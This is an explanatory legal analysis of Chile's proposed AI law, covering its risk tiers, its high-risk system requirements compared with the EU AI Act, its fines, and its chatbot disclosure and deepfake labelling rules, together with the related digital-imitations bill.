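# High-risk obligations and transparency duties in Chile's artificial intelligence bill (Boletín 16821-19)

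## The bill, its risk levels and its progress through Congress

Chile's artificial intelligence bill (Boletín 16821-19) would regulate AI systems according to the risk posed by their use. It would ban a few uses, attach safety and control duties to others, and require disclosure where people might not realise they are dealing with a machine. The bill has not become law. Its duties exist in two versions: the one President Gabriel Boric's government introduced in May 2024 (the 2024 text), and a shorter one that the Chamber of Deputies approved in 2025 and sent to the Senate (the Chamber text). A third version is pending. On Friday 4 December 2026, President José Antonio Kast's government filed an amendment that would replace the whole bill (the replacement text), according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA que* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026).

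### From the deputies' motion to the Chamber text

Eight deputies, from parties as far apart as the Communists and the Christian Democrats, filed the first proposal on 24 April 2023, a motion on AI, robotics and related technologies (Boletín 15869-19). Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a legislative tracking sheet, lists them. The motion, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica* (2024), would have had a national AI commission evaluate and authorise systems. The Chamber heard from about 100 experts on the motion over eight months, according to slides by then science minister Aisén Etcheverry, which the business forum ICARE (2024) published. Meanwhile, the Senate ran a working group of more than 100 specialists in five sub-groups.

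Boric's government then wrote its own bill and sent it to Congress on 7 May 2024, and the Chamber merged the two bills. The full text, with the president's explanatory message, is Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024). The bill creates no authorising commission. Most AI systems could go on the market without prior approval, and their duties would depend on their risk. In the message, the president acknowledges the bill's similarity to the European Union's AI Act, which also uses four risk levels. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation from June 2025, also lists UNESCO and OECD principles and the work of both houses' science committees as sources.

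The bill as filed in 2024 has 31 permanent articles. The Supreme Court also counted 31, along with four transitory articles, in its *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024). *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critical analysis from the Universidad Católica, lists ten titles and four transitory articles but incorrectly gives the number of permanent articles as 32.

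The text shrank a good deal in the Chamber, where the government itself filed amendments on five occasions. It reached the Senate with six titles, 18 permanent articles and one transitory article. Amunátegui and colleagues describe what is left: purpose, scope, definitions and principles, a classification of uses by risk, support for innovation, confidentiality, and infringements and sanctions. Four titles of the 2024 text have no obvious counterpart in that description:

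- serious incidents, which let anyone report to the supervisor a death, a grave disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights involving an AI system;
- governance, which created an advisory council and gave the supervisor its powers;
- the final provisions, which left the list of high-risk and limited-risk systems to a regulation;
- amendments to other laws, which consisted of a copyright exception for large-scale data analysis.

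This is an inference from headings, and individual rules may have moved into the surviving titles. The supervision rules seem to have moved, because the Senate's account of the bill, as reported in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de*, still includes a public body that would check compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems.

### The four risk levels

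Article 5 of the 2024 text classifies uses of AI systems, so the same model can have different risk levels depending on its use. The government illustrated this in its announcement, carried in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024), by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that recommends music.

The bill prohibits AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk, meaning those its drafters considered incompatible with fundamental rights. Article 6 lists seven. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour, socioeconomic level or personality in a way that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. The others are subliminal manipulation that causes harm, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, biometric categorisation from sensitive data, real-time remote biometric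 identification in public spaces, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion inference in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools. Some of these bans have wide exceptions. For example, police and prosecutors could still use real-time biometric identification to prevent, investigate or punish crimes.

A high-risk system is one that presents a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumers' rights. The 2024 text defines significance by the combined severity, intensity, probability and duration of the risk and its capacity to affect one or more people, but gives no examples. The Senate's account of the bill mentions education, employment, health and public order as fields with stricter duties, so software that ranks job applicants is a reasonable example. Such a system would be lawful if it met safety and control requirements.

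Limited-risk systems pose a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error through their interaction with people. A customer-service chatbot is a typical example, and the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems have "no evident risk". The music recommender would probably fall into this category, with no specific duties beyond the bill's general principles.

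Under the 2024 text, Congress would list the unacceptable uses in the statute, while the high-risk and limited-risk lists would come later, in a regulation issued through the Ministry of Science (article 30). A new Technical Advisory Council on AI would propose those two lists and update them at least every two years. The science minister or the minister's delegate would chair the council, which would have 15 other members: eight from ministries and public agencies, three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. The minister would appoint the academic, industry and civil society members. Because the council would only advise, and the government would hold a majority on it, the executive would in practice control the lists.

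Those lists matter more than the definitions because Article 30 ties the high-risk duties to the systems on the list. This suggests that a system could meet the definition of high risk and still escape the duties if it was not listed. The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have 12 months from publication to issue the regulation. A law published in November could therefore be in force for most of a year before the list existed.

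It is less clear how the Chamber text assigns uses to the high-risk level. If the council and the article on the regulation were both removed, some other provision has to do this, and the fields in the Senate's account may come from the statute itself.

Amunátegui and colleagues object to the whole method. They argue that general-purpose models can do almost anything, so nobody can sort them in advance by function, and that a single framework ends up too heavy for some systems and too light for others. They prefer sector-specific rules, together with general technical standards for how developers build models. Their objection is stronger for developers of general models than for whoever puts a system to use, since a hospital or a bank knows what it is using the system for. The 2024 text defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the provider states in its instructions and advertising,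 but that helps little when the stated purpose is to assist with any task.

### Whom the bill binds

In the 2024 text, "operator" covers everyone with duties. A provider is a person, company or state body that develops an AI system to place it on the market or put it into service, whether paid or free. An implementer is anyone who uses a system, except for private use; EU law calls this role a "deployer". Importers bring in systems that carry a foreign company's name or brand, and distributors sell systems in Chile without altering them. The bill also covers providers' authorised representatives.

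Article 2 covers providers and implementers abroad whenever someone uses their system's output in Chile, so an overseas company that scores loan applications for a Chilean bank would fall under the law even without an office in the country. The Senate's account describes a narrower scope, limited to national or foreign operators "domiciled in Chile". That wording may be loose, but if it accurately describes the Chamber text, the deputies cut the bill's reach considerably.

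The 2024 text has three exemptions. The first covers national defence, and the defence ministry would list the exempt systems in a confidential resolution. The second covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The third covers free and open-source components, unless a provider markets them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

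### Supervision and fines

The 2024 text puts Chile's data protection agency in charge of enforcement, on the reasoning that every AI system depends on data. The agency could demand information from any operator, summon witnesses, handle complaints from people affected and impose fines. It could open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint. The operator would then have 15 working days to answer the charges, and the agency would have to finish within six months.

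The bill has three grades of fines, each with a ceiling in UTM, the monthly tax unit in which Chilean law sets fines. The table converts the ceilings at 72,802 pesos per UTM and 1,027.82 pesos per dollar, the rates given with Olmos and Rivera's report in December 2026.

| Grade | Breach | Ceiling | In pesos | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (*leve*) | Transparency duties for limited-risk systems | 5,000 UTM | 364 million | 354,000 |
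| Serious (*grave*) | Article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | 728 million | 708,000 |
| Very serious (*gravísima*) | Putting a prohibited system into service, or using one | 20,000 UTM | 1,456 million | 1.4 million |

The agency would weigh an operator's size and annual sales, the duration of the breach and the operator's efforts to repair the damage, but it could not exceed these fixed ceilings however large the company. US$1.4 million is not much of a deterrent for a multinational. CNN Chile's description of the bill before the Senate still includes the top ceiling.

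The list of infringements also does not clearly cover every breach. Article 5 prohibits placing an unacceptable-risk system on the market, but the very serious grade covers only putting it into service and using it. The serious grade refers only to article 8, so if an operator failed to withdraw a defective high-risk system (article 9) or to monitor one after sale (article 10), the breach would not clearly fall into any grade.

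In addition to fines, Article 28 lets anyone harmed by the use of an AI system sue the operator for damages and for an end to the harmful conduct, under a faster civil procedure. The Supreme Court endorsed that procedure in its report of 21 June 2024. Congress had consulted the Court on how operators could challenge the agency in court, and the Court found the bill broadly in line with the model it recommends for disputes with public bodies. It did not assess the bill's risk levels, and its criticisms of the rules on challenges were technical. For instance, the bill would send each case to the court of appeals where the claimant lives, whereas the Court prefers to let claimants choose among several places connected with the decision. The Court also wanted claimants to have a chance to correct defective filings, and it asked the drafters to specify what kind of further appeal they meant.

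The agency did not exist when Boric's government introduced the bill. Congress created it later in 2024 through Law 21,719 on personal data, which was originally due to enter into force on 1 December 2026. A postponement to December 2027 is unconfirmed, so it is uncertain whether the law is in force. The postponement might make little difference to the AI bill, because under the bill's 2024 text, an AI law published during 2027 would apply from January 2028, a month after the later date. However, a one-month gap would leave the new agency very little time to prepare for AI as well as personal data.

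### The Senate stage

The bill has spent 2026 in the Senate's committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation, which waited several months for the government. On 30 August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley sobre Inteligencia* (2026) reported that a complete replacement would arrive within days. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was calling Boric's bill incongruous. A week later, the ministry was still preparing the amendment, according to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026).

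It had not arrived by early November, and the committee, chaired by Senator Rojo Edwards, unanimously approved the bill in general without it, as CNN Chile reported on 4 November. Approval in general means only that the senators agree to legislate on the subject; they take up the individual articles afterwards. Also on 4 November, Cooperativa's *Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA abrió nuevo* (2026) described objections to Lincolao's draft from the finance ministry, the ministry that manages relations with Congress and the president's own advisers. These objections probably account for much of the delay.

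The committee's vote left the bill ready for the full Senate. The committee also set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, and the government filed its replacement text that day. Whether the full Senate has voted is unconfirmed. The Senate usually opens a bill to amendments after the floor approves it in general, so the December filing is consistent with a November vote but does not confirm one.

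If the Senate changes the Chamber's text, the bill goes back to the deputies, who must accept the changes or send the dispute to a joint committee of both houses. A new Chamber would make that decision, because the elections of November 2025 renewed all its seats after the previous Chamber had approved its version.

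## What the bill requires of high-risk systems

Articles 7 to 10 of the 2024 text contain the requirements that high-risk systems would have to meet. The Chamber kept the high-risk level and reworded its definition, but the number of requirements it kept is unconfirmed.

### The high-risk test

Article 7 of the 2024 text sets a test of significant risk to five interests, including health and consumers' rights. The test applies whether the system is a safety component of a product or the product itself, even if it has not reached the market. Article 5 is looser and covers "autonomous" systems and safety components that can negatively affect the same interests, especially if they fail or are used improperly.

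The Chamber text merges the two. Its article 6, which Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce, covers uses of autonomous systems or safety components that present a significant risk to people's fundamental rights, again especially in cases of failure or misuse. Health, safety, the environment and consumers' rights no longer appear as separate grounds. Most of these grounds are still covered as fundamental rights, because Chile's Constitution protects life, physical and psychological integrity, health and an unpolluted environment. It has no general guarantee for consumers, so a system that merely misled shoppers might no longer count as high-risk.

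Neither definition names a field of activity; employment and the other fields mentioned earlier come from the Senate's account of the bill. Peru's rules name recruitment and dismissal as high-risk uses, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The EU AI Act also lists recruitment, in an annex. The Chilean bill adopts only the levels of the EU's risk classification, although Ius Laboris (2025), a network of employment lawyers, describes it as adopting the classification. EU legislators decided which uses are high-risk, while Chile's 2024 text leaves the list to a regulation.

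In 2024 the government said, in a statement carried by Semanario Local, that each company would classify its own systems against that list. However, Amunátegui and colleagues and CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* both report that the Chamber removed the advisory council that was to propose the list. Without a list, companies would have to decide for themselves what "significant risk" means.

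An employer in Santiago might pay a foreign company for a tool that ranks job applicants. The Constitution forbids job discrimination on grounds other than ability or suitability, so a biased ranking would threaten a constitutional right. One unfair rejection does limited harm, but the tool could repeat the same error for thousands of applicants over several years, which makes a high-risk classification likely. The provider's best counterargument would be that the tool is not "autonomous" because a recruiter still chooses whom to hire, but this fails if the word means stand-alone. The 2024 text does not define it, but it probably has that meaning, because both texts contrast autonomous systems with components of products.

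### Who has to meet the requirements

Article 8 of the 2024 text contains seven rules, and breaking any of them is a serious infringement. Carey's *Ingresa a la Cámara de Diputados proyecto de ley que regula los* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists them as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rule also covers accuracy and robustness.

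Most of the rules set requirements for the system without naming who must meet them. The EU Act makes providers responsible for the equivalent requirements and gives implementers separate duties. In Chile's bill, readers have to infer the division from who can do the work. Most of article 8 would fall on the provider, since it designs the system.

The Chamber text seems to have kept at least some of these rules. Amunátegui and colleagues report that in 2025 the science ministry maintained that high-risk systems would have to meet requirements but would not need prior authorisation. Digital Policy Alert's *Draft law on AI regulation* says the version that the deputies passed on 13 October 2025 requires systems to be designed to allow human control and monitoring, but this may refer to the bill's general principles, which cover all AI systems. A tracker by the law firm Morrison Foerster lists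 risk management, human oversight, security and incident response, but doesn't distinguish the 2024 text from the Chamber text. None of these sources shows whether the deputies kept, softened or dropped any particular rule's wording, so the details below come from the 2024 text.

### The requirements one by one

Article 8(a), on risk management, requires operators to assess risks continuously throughout the system's life, with periodic reviews and updates to make failures less likely. Operators must include contingency measures, and may build all this into risk procedures they already have under other laws. In the example, the provider would test before release, and again after each update, whether the tool ranks women or older applicants lower without good reason. The employer's duty would begin when it started using the tool. For instance, it would need to reassess the risks before ranking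 engineers with a tool that the provider had tested only on sales staff.

The data governance rule (article 8(b)) applies to systems that involve training models on data. Their data governance must suit the context and purpose of use, as far as is technically feasible in the market segment. Operators should also try to incorporate internationally accepted standards for data and security. The rule does not mention representative data or checks for bias, which matter most in a hiring tool. If the provider trained its tool on another country's hiring decisions, the tool might undervalue Chilean degrees. Only the provider could correct this, because the employer would not normally see the training data.

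Amunátegui and colleagues would require a legal audit of training data to check that developers complied with Chile's data protection and anti-discrimination laws. They think it is a mistake to judge the data by abstract ethical principles.

The technical documentation (article 8(c)) must be understandable and show that the system complies with the law. The provider would write it, presumably before sale, although the article sets no deadline. In his message to Congress, President Boric described the rule as a publicity measure that would make the system's technical workings transparent. But the article does not require anyone to publish the documents, and article 23 protects source code and trade secrets.

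The record-keeping rule (article 8(d)) requires designers to make the system able to record information and security events while it runs. In a hiring tool, useful records would show which version ranked which applicants. But the rule does not require the employer to turn recording on or to keep the records for any length of time, so there might be no records to examine if a rejected applicant complained.

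The transparency rule (article 8(e)) requires a system to be transparent enough for operators and recipients (*destinatarios*) to understand reasonably well how it works. When the system goes on the market, operators must also have the best available technical means of interpreting its output. The provider would therefore have to help the employer understand why an applicant came fortieth. It is unclear whether applicants count as recipients. Even if they do, the rule entitles them only to a general understanding of the system, not to the reasons for their own ranking. Amunátegui and colleagues propose a right to intelligible reasons, but only when a public institution uses the system.

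Article 8(f), on human oversight, requires the provider to build a system that technically trained people can supervise, in proportion to its risks. It is the only rule in article 8 that explicitly covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The rule regulates only the system's design, so it does not oblige the employer to have a trained person review the rankings. An employer could buy a tool that meets the rule and then interview the top ten applicants without any such review. The bill's general principles include human control of AI systems in use, but the bill does not list breaching a principle as an infringement.

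Article 8(g) requires high-risk systems to have an "adequate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Designers must build in security from the start and as the default setting. Accuracy is hard to measure in recruitment, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The provider would need a substitute measure, such as agreement with experienced recruiters, which could reproduce the recruiters' biases. Amunátegui and colleagues also criticise the bill for ignoring manipulation of the data that developers use to build AI systems.

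### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The seven rules correspond closely to articles 9 to 15 of the EU Act, but the EU wording is much more detailed.

| EU article | What it adds to the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 9: risk management | A sequence of steps, from identifying foreseeable risks to adopting measures against them, and tests against metrics set in advance |
| 10: data governance | Relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible, and checks for bias |
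| 11: technical documentation | A file completed before sale, with its minimum contents listed in an annex |
| 12: record-keeping | Automatic logs, which articles 19 and 26 require providers and implementers to keep for at least six months |
| 13: information for implementers | Instructions for use that cover accuracy, known risks and oversight measures |
| 14: human oversight | Design that lets supervisors understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it |
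| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy figures in the instructions, and defences against attacks such as tampering with training data |

Several phrases in the Chilean bill closely follow the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, including one that limits the data governance requirement to what is "technically feasible". The final EU AI Act dropped that limit.

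The EU Act also gives an employer duties that have no counterpart in article 8. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and inform workers and applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and incidents

The 2024 text makes implementers responsible for monitoring after release (article 10). The Santiago employer in the example would have to set up and document a system for tracking the tool's performance, perhaps by comparing its shortlists by sex and age. The EU Act puts this duty on the provider, who can gather evidence from all its customers. The Chilean article may contain a drafting error. It describes monitoring based on data "provided by implementers", which suggests that someone else does the monitoring, and the EU article has nearly the same phrase. But the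 president's message also assigns the duty to implementers, so the drafters may have meant to give it to them.

If a high-risk system does not comply with the rules, the operator must immediately deactivate it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, with help from the operator's technology supplier where appropriate (article 9). The EU Act also lets the provider correct the system. Read literally, the Chilean article would make an employer stop using a hiring tool over a minor gap in its documentation, although the future regulation could specify milder measures.

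Article 13 would make reporting a serious incident optional. The data protection agency would pass any report on to the operator, which would have to notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident. Serious incidents include violations of fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that systematically rejected women could qualify. The definition also includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The EU Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

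The Chamber text still defines an incident. In the wording that Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce, the definition covers only actual consequences, no longer near misses, and now includes copyright violations. This does not prove that a reporting procedure remains in the bill, because they also found a definition of emotion recognition systems that the rest of the text never uses.

### Missing standards and the EU's timetable

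Under article 30 of the 2024 text, a regulation would set the minimum content of each article 8 rule and how to comply with it. Until the science ministry issued that regulation, the provider of the hiring tool would know that the tool's accuracy had to be adequate, but not what level was enough. The regulation could also set different standards for smaller firms.

The 2024 text has no formal conformity assessment, the procedure in which an EU provider shows that a system meets the requirements before selling it. EU providers of recruitment tools do this assessment themselves, which narrows the difference, but they must also sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Under the EU Act, a provider that follows harmonised technical standards is presumed to comply. The 2024 text refers to recognised standards but does not name any or give them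 this effect.

Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, articles 9 to 15 were to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. It is unconfirmed whether the postponement became law.

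### When the provider has no domicile in Chile

The 2024 text would cover the foreign provider in the example because the employer uses the tool's output in Chile. The text defines an authorised representative as a person or company domiciled in Chile that accepts a written mandate to fulfil the provider's duties, but no article requires a foreign provider to appoint one. The EU Act does require this of non-EU providers of high-risk systems. The agency could send charges to the provider by email, but collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Chile would be harder.

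The agency would find it easier to pursue the employer than the foreign provider. Because article 8 does not specify who must comply, the agency could try to hold the employer responsible for design failures the employer had no power to prevent. This risk would grow if the Chamber text covers only operators domiciled in Chile, as the Senate's account suggests, because the law would then not apply to the provider. An employer could protect itself by requiring documentation, access to records and compensation for fines in its contract, but a small firm has little bargaining power with a large foreign provider.

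A rejected applicant who sued for damages would face a similar problem. Diez Ringele (2024), in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, notes that the 2024 text allows claims against the "operator" but bases liability on fault. The applicant would therefore have to prove whether the provider or the employer was at fault, even though neither may be able to explain the ranking. The text does not presume fault or causation, nor does it make operators jointly liable. Diez Ringele recommends giving victims access to companies' evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, as in an EU AI liability proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn.

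### General-purpose models and the Universidad Católica critique

If the employer cancels the hiring tool, pastes the applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them, the use is the same, so the risk level should be too. But the requirements on risk management, data governance and transparency all refer to the system's intended purpose, and the chatbot's provider may have stated only a very general purpose or prohibited hiring decisions in its terms. The provider would have no reason to document how well the chatbot ranks applicants for jobs in Santiago, and the employer could not produce that evidence for the underlying model.

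Amunátegui and colleagues object to classifying AI by function because of cases like this. They compare a framework law on AI to one on electricity or mathematics. They also argue that classifying systems in advance makes innovators bear the burden of uncertainty but offers no compensation to people whom AI harms. Their report cites a 2024 consultation in which experts raised the concern that companies without the resources to comply might not declare that they use AI.

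Their alternative of sectoral rules and general technical standards would remove the risk levels and the related fines. The standards would cover things like traceability and testing. Developers certified as complying with an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, would be legally presumed to have taken due care. Courts would decide compensation, normally after proof of fault. Public bodies would need an audit before using AI to allocate benefits or decide people's rights.

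This would probably do little for the applicants in the example. The report's priority sectors are consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices, not employment. A certificate could also make a claim harder to win even though it wouldn't show that the ranking was fair, since ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular system performs.

The bill's defenders reply that it regulates uses rather than models. Camila Aguayo, an adviser to the science minister, presented the bill to business representatives in June 2025. Cámara de Comercio de Santiago's *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo JUNIO 2025* (2025) records the argument that risk levels make it possible to assign responsibilities to operators. According to slides on the government's bill, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, each operator's duties depend on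 its involvement in the system and control over it.

The reply answers the objection about classification. Amunátegui and colleagues themselves note that a chatbot poses different risks in customer service than in surgery, which is a reason to classify uses. A regulator can decide that ranking job applicants is high-risk without predicting everything a model can do.

It does not resolve the objection about duties, because most of article 8 concerns design and development, and an employer has no control over how someone else built a general-purpose model. The Chamber text makes it harder to separate uses from models, because its article 6 defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating AI systems.

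The EU Act deals with this problem more directly. An employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, and model developers must give technical information to companies that build their models into other systems. The employer with the chatbot could still have duties it cannot fulfil, because developers don't have to give this information to customers who only use a chatbot. The 2024 text has neither rule. Its closest equivalent requires technology suppliers to help an operator withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules.

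## Disclosure of AI interaction and labelling of synthetic content

The 2024 text would require disclosure when people converse with a machine, such as a shop's chatbot, but would not require anyone to label synthetic photographs, voices or videos. A separate bill on digital imitations of people (Boletín 17795-19) covers part of that gap, relying on consent instead of labels.

### What limited-risk systems must disclose

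Article 11 of the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's 2024 text defines a limited-risk system as one whose use presents a non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error from its interaction with people. The president's message explains that an AI system can reach wrong or biased conclusions even when it does not malfunction, and so mislead people. Disclosure is a light remedy for this small risk, letting customers know that a machine is answering so that they can check the answer or ask for a person. It works better against deception than against error, since customers still don't know which answers are wrong.

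Article 12 requires providers and implementers to try to ensure (*procurarán*) that the system's design allows people to learn that they are interacting with AI. The system itself, the provider or "the user" must tell them in a clear, intelligible and timely way. *Procurarán* makes this a duty of effort, so a shop whose notice failed to appear could argue that it had tried. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to ensure the result.

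The 2024 text does not define "the user". The sentence closely follows the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU Act. Early EU drafts used "user" for what the final Act calls a deployer, so the Chilean drafters probably meant the implementer, not the customer.

The article does not prescribe a form for the disclosure. A line of text at the start of a chat or a spoken sentence at the start of a call would be enough, but a hidden code would not, because people could not perceive it. "Timely" presumably means before someone relies on the answers, but the article does not specify a time.

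There are two exceptions:

- Nobody has to give notice where the circumstances and context make it obvious that the system is AI. The text does not say to whom it must be obvious. The EU Act uses a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person as its standard.
- The duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. It does apply if the public can use the system to report crimes.

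The provision on fines does not fit this structure well. According to the Supreme Court's summary, article 24 makes breaching the transparency duty in article 11 a minor infringement. Article 11 states the duty only in general terms, and the exceptions are in article 12. A court would probably read the two articles together, but the text does not require this. The duty also depends on the same future regulation as the high-risk rules, so it would not apply even to an ordinary chatbot until the science ministry listed that use.

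Whether the Chamber text keeps articles 11 and 12 is unconfirmed. The outline by Amunátegui and colleagues has no separate title for limited-risk systems, so the deputies may have moved, reworded or dropped the duty.

### Systems that could owe two kinds of information

The notice in article 12 is for the public and contains a single fact, whereas article 8(e) requires high-risk systems to be reasonably understandable.

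A single system could be subject to both the high-risk obligations and the transparency duty in article 12. For example, if a clinic uses a chatbot to decide which patients need urgent care, a wrong answer could seriously harm someone's health, which suggests high risk, and a patient might also mistake the chatbot for a nurse. The 2024 text does not say whether the regulation could put one use on both lists. If the ministry listed the chatbot only as high-risk, article 12 would not apply, and the patient might have a weaker right to be told about the machine than a customer using a shop's chatbot.

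The general transparency principle in article 4(d) partly fills this gap. It applies at every risk level and requires that people know they are dealing with AI when this would help them make decisions about their rights, safety or privacy. It also calls for information, where appropriate, on how the system reached its results and what its limitations are. But as with the other principles, breaching it carries no fine. The EU Act avoids this gap by stating that its disclosure duties apply in addition to the high-risk requirements.

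### Labels for synthetic content

The 2024 text contains no general duty to label synthetic content, visibly or in machine-readable form. Diez Ringele (2026), in *Deepfakes, inteligencia artificial generativa y derecho a la integridad digital*, found neither a labelling duty nor a definition of a deepfake or an equivalent term, which he calls a significant gap. His analysis does not establish whether the Chamber text has the same gap, because he cites articles up to number 28 and the Chamber text has only 18.

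The government knew about labelling when it wrote the bill. The president's message mentions both China's requirement that AI producers identify synthetic content and US companies' voluntary commitments to make AI-generated material identifiable. The European Parliament's draft also had a paragraph on deepfakes near the sentence that the Chilean text follows.

Article 50 of the final EU Act requires both kinds of label, from different operators. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format that lets software detect it as artificial. Implementers who produce a deepfake must disclose to people that AI generated or altered it. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

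The Act also requires disclosure that AI generated a text when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. People must receive the information no later than their first interaction or exposure. Implementers must also tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. The 2024 text bans emotion inference in places such as schools and offices, but does not expressly require a shop to tell customers that its cameras infer their emotions.

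Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers with generators already on the market by that date have until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. The extension's adoption and final date are unconfirmed.

### The bill on digital imitations

Deputies introduced Boletín 17795-19 on 21 August 2025. The Chamber approved it in general in July 2026 with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). A month later, Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026) also reported an approval, but it is unclear whether this was a further vote. The details below come from Diez Ringele's account of the bill as introduced, and deputies may have changed the bill since.

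The bill would give everyone an exclusive right to authorise AI reproductions of their image, body or voice, which it calls a right to digital integrity. Nobody could generate, share or store a realistic imitation of someone without that person's prior, express, informed and verifiable consent, which the person could withdraw at any time. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with heirs deciding whether to consent.

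Platforms would have 72 hours to deal with unlawful imitations. Diez Ringele considers this too slow, because most of the damage happens in the first hours, and compares it with the 48 hours allowed by the US Take It Down Act. Fines would range from 100 to 1,000 UTM, or about US$7,000 to US$71,000. He objects that the bill does not adjust fines to the offender's means.

A consent requirement protects the person whose face or voice is copied, while a label protects the audience. An advertiser who cloned an actor's voice without permission would break the imitations bill even if the advertisement disclosed that the voice was artificial. With the actor's permission, the advertisement would be lawful under that bill even if every listener believed the actor had recorded it. A fake photograph of a flooded street imitates nobody, so only a labelling rule could cover it.

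The two bills would overlap where a system both talks to people and imitates someone. If a shop's telephone assistant used the actor's cloned voice, the shop would have to tell callers about the AI and obtain the actor's consent. Both bills would also apply to sexual deepfakes. Article 6 of the 2024 text bans AI systems that harm people's honour, integrity and free sexual development, particularly children's. The government's example, reported by Radio Nuevo Mundo, was systems for making sexual deepfakes that exploit minors. The imitations bill would prohibit the resulting images, but Diez Ringele points out that it covers only the use of AI and not the sale of tools made for such imitations, which the AI bill would prohibit.

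### Five cases

The table applies the three sets of rules to everyday examples. It assumes that the regulation lists the shop's chatbot as limited-risk.

| Case | AI bill (2024 text) | EU Act, Article 50 | Imitations bill (as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot | Notice to customers, unless obvious | The same | Consent, only if it imitates a real person |
| An advertisement with a cloned voice | Probably nothing | Machine-readable mark; disclosure if the voice passes for a real person's | Consent of the person imitated |
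| A news photograph retouched with AI | Probably nothing | Nothing for standard editing; disclosure if the result is a deepfake | Unclear |
| A satirical video of a politician | Unclear, probably nothing | Machine-readable mark; disclosure that does not spoil the work | Exempt under conditions |
| An email that AI corrected | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The 2024 text clearly covers only the chatbot. If the shop calls it "Camila" and gives it a photograph of a woman, the exception for obvious cases should not apply. Labelling the chat window "virtual assistant" may be sufficient notice.

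The advertisement is a harder case because article 12 protects people "exposed" to an AI system, which could include listeners. However, they must be told that they are interacting with an AI system, which would be untrue of a recording. The consumer protection principle calls for truthful information, but again, breaching it carries no fine.

Diez Ringele thinks artistic or parodic deepfakes could count as limited-risk and fall under the duty to inform. That reading fits a live avatar that answers questions better than it fits a finished video. He also notes that the 2024 text has no rules on how to warn viewers within a video.

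The imitations bill exempts satire that is clearly identifiable as such and causes no serious harm or disinformation. Diez Ringele warns that these vague conditions could discourage people from mocking politicians, since a judge or regulator would decide afterwards whether the joke was clear enough. A label could help a satirist meet the first condition, but the bill has no provision that makes a label sufficient.

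The exception for informative uses fits news photographs poorly because it covers only manifestly unreal content, and news photographs are supposed to look real. An editor who uses AI to brighten a picture hardly imitates anyone, but using it to open a minister's closed eyes arguably simulates the minister's expression and might require consent.

The corrected email still comes from a person, so its reader isn't interacting with an AI system. If the shop let an AI system write and send replies on its own, customers would be dealing with a chatbot by email and should get the notice.

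### Whether labels and watermarks work

The two main kinds of machine-readable marks are metadata, which is information attached to a file, and watermarks, which are patterns in the content itself that people cannot see or hear. Metadata is easy to lose. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora that carried such metadata and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description.

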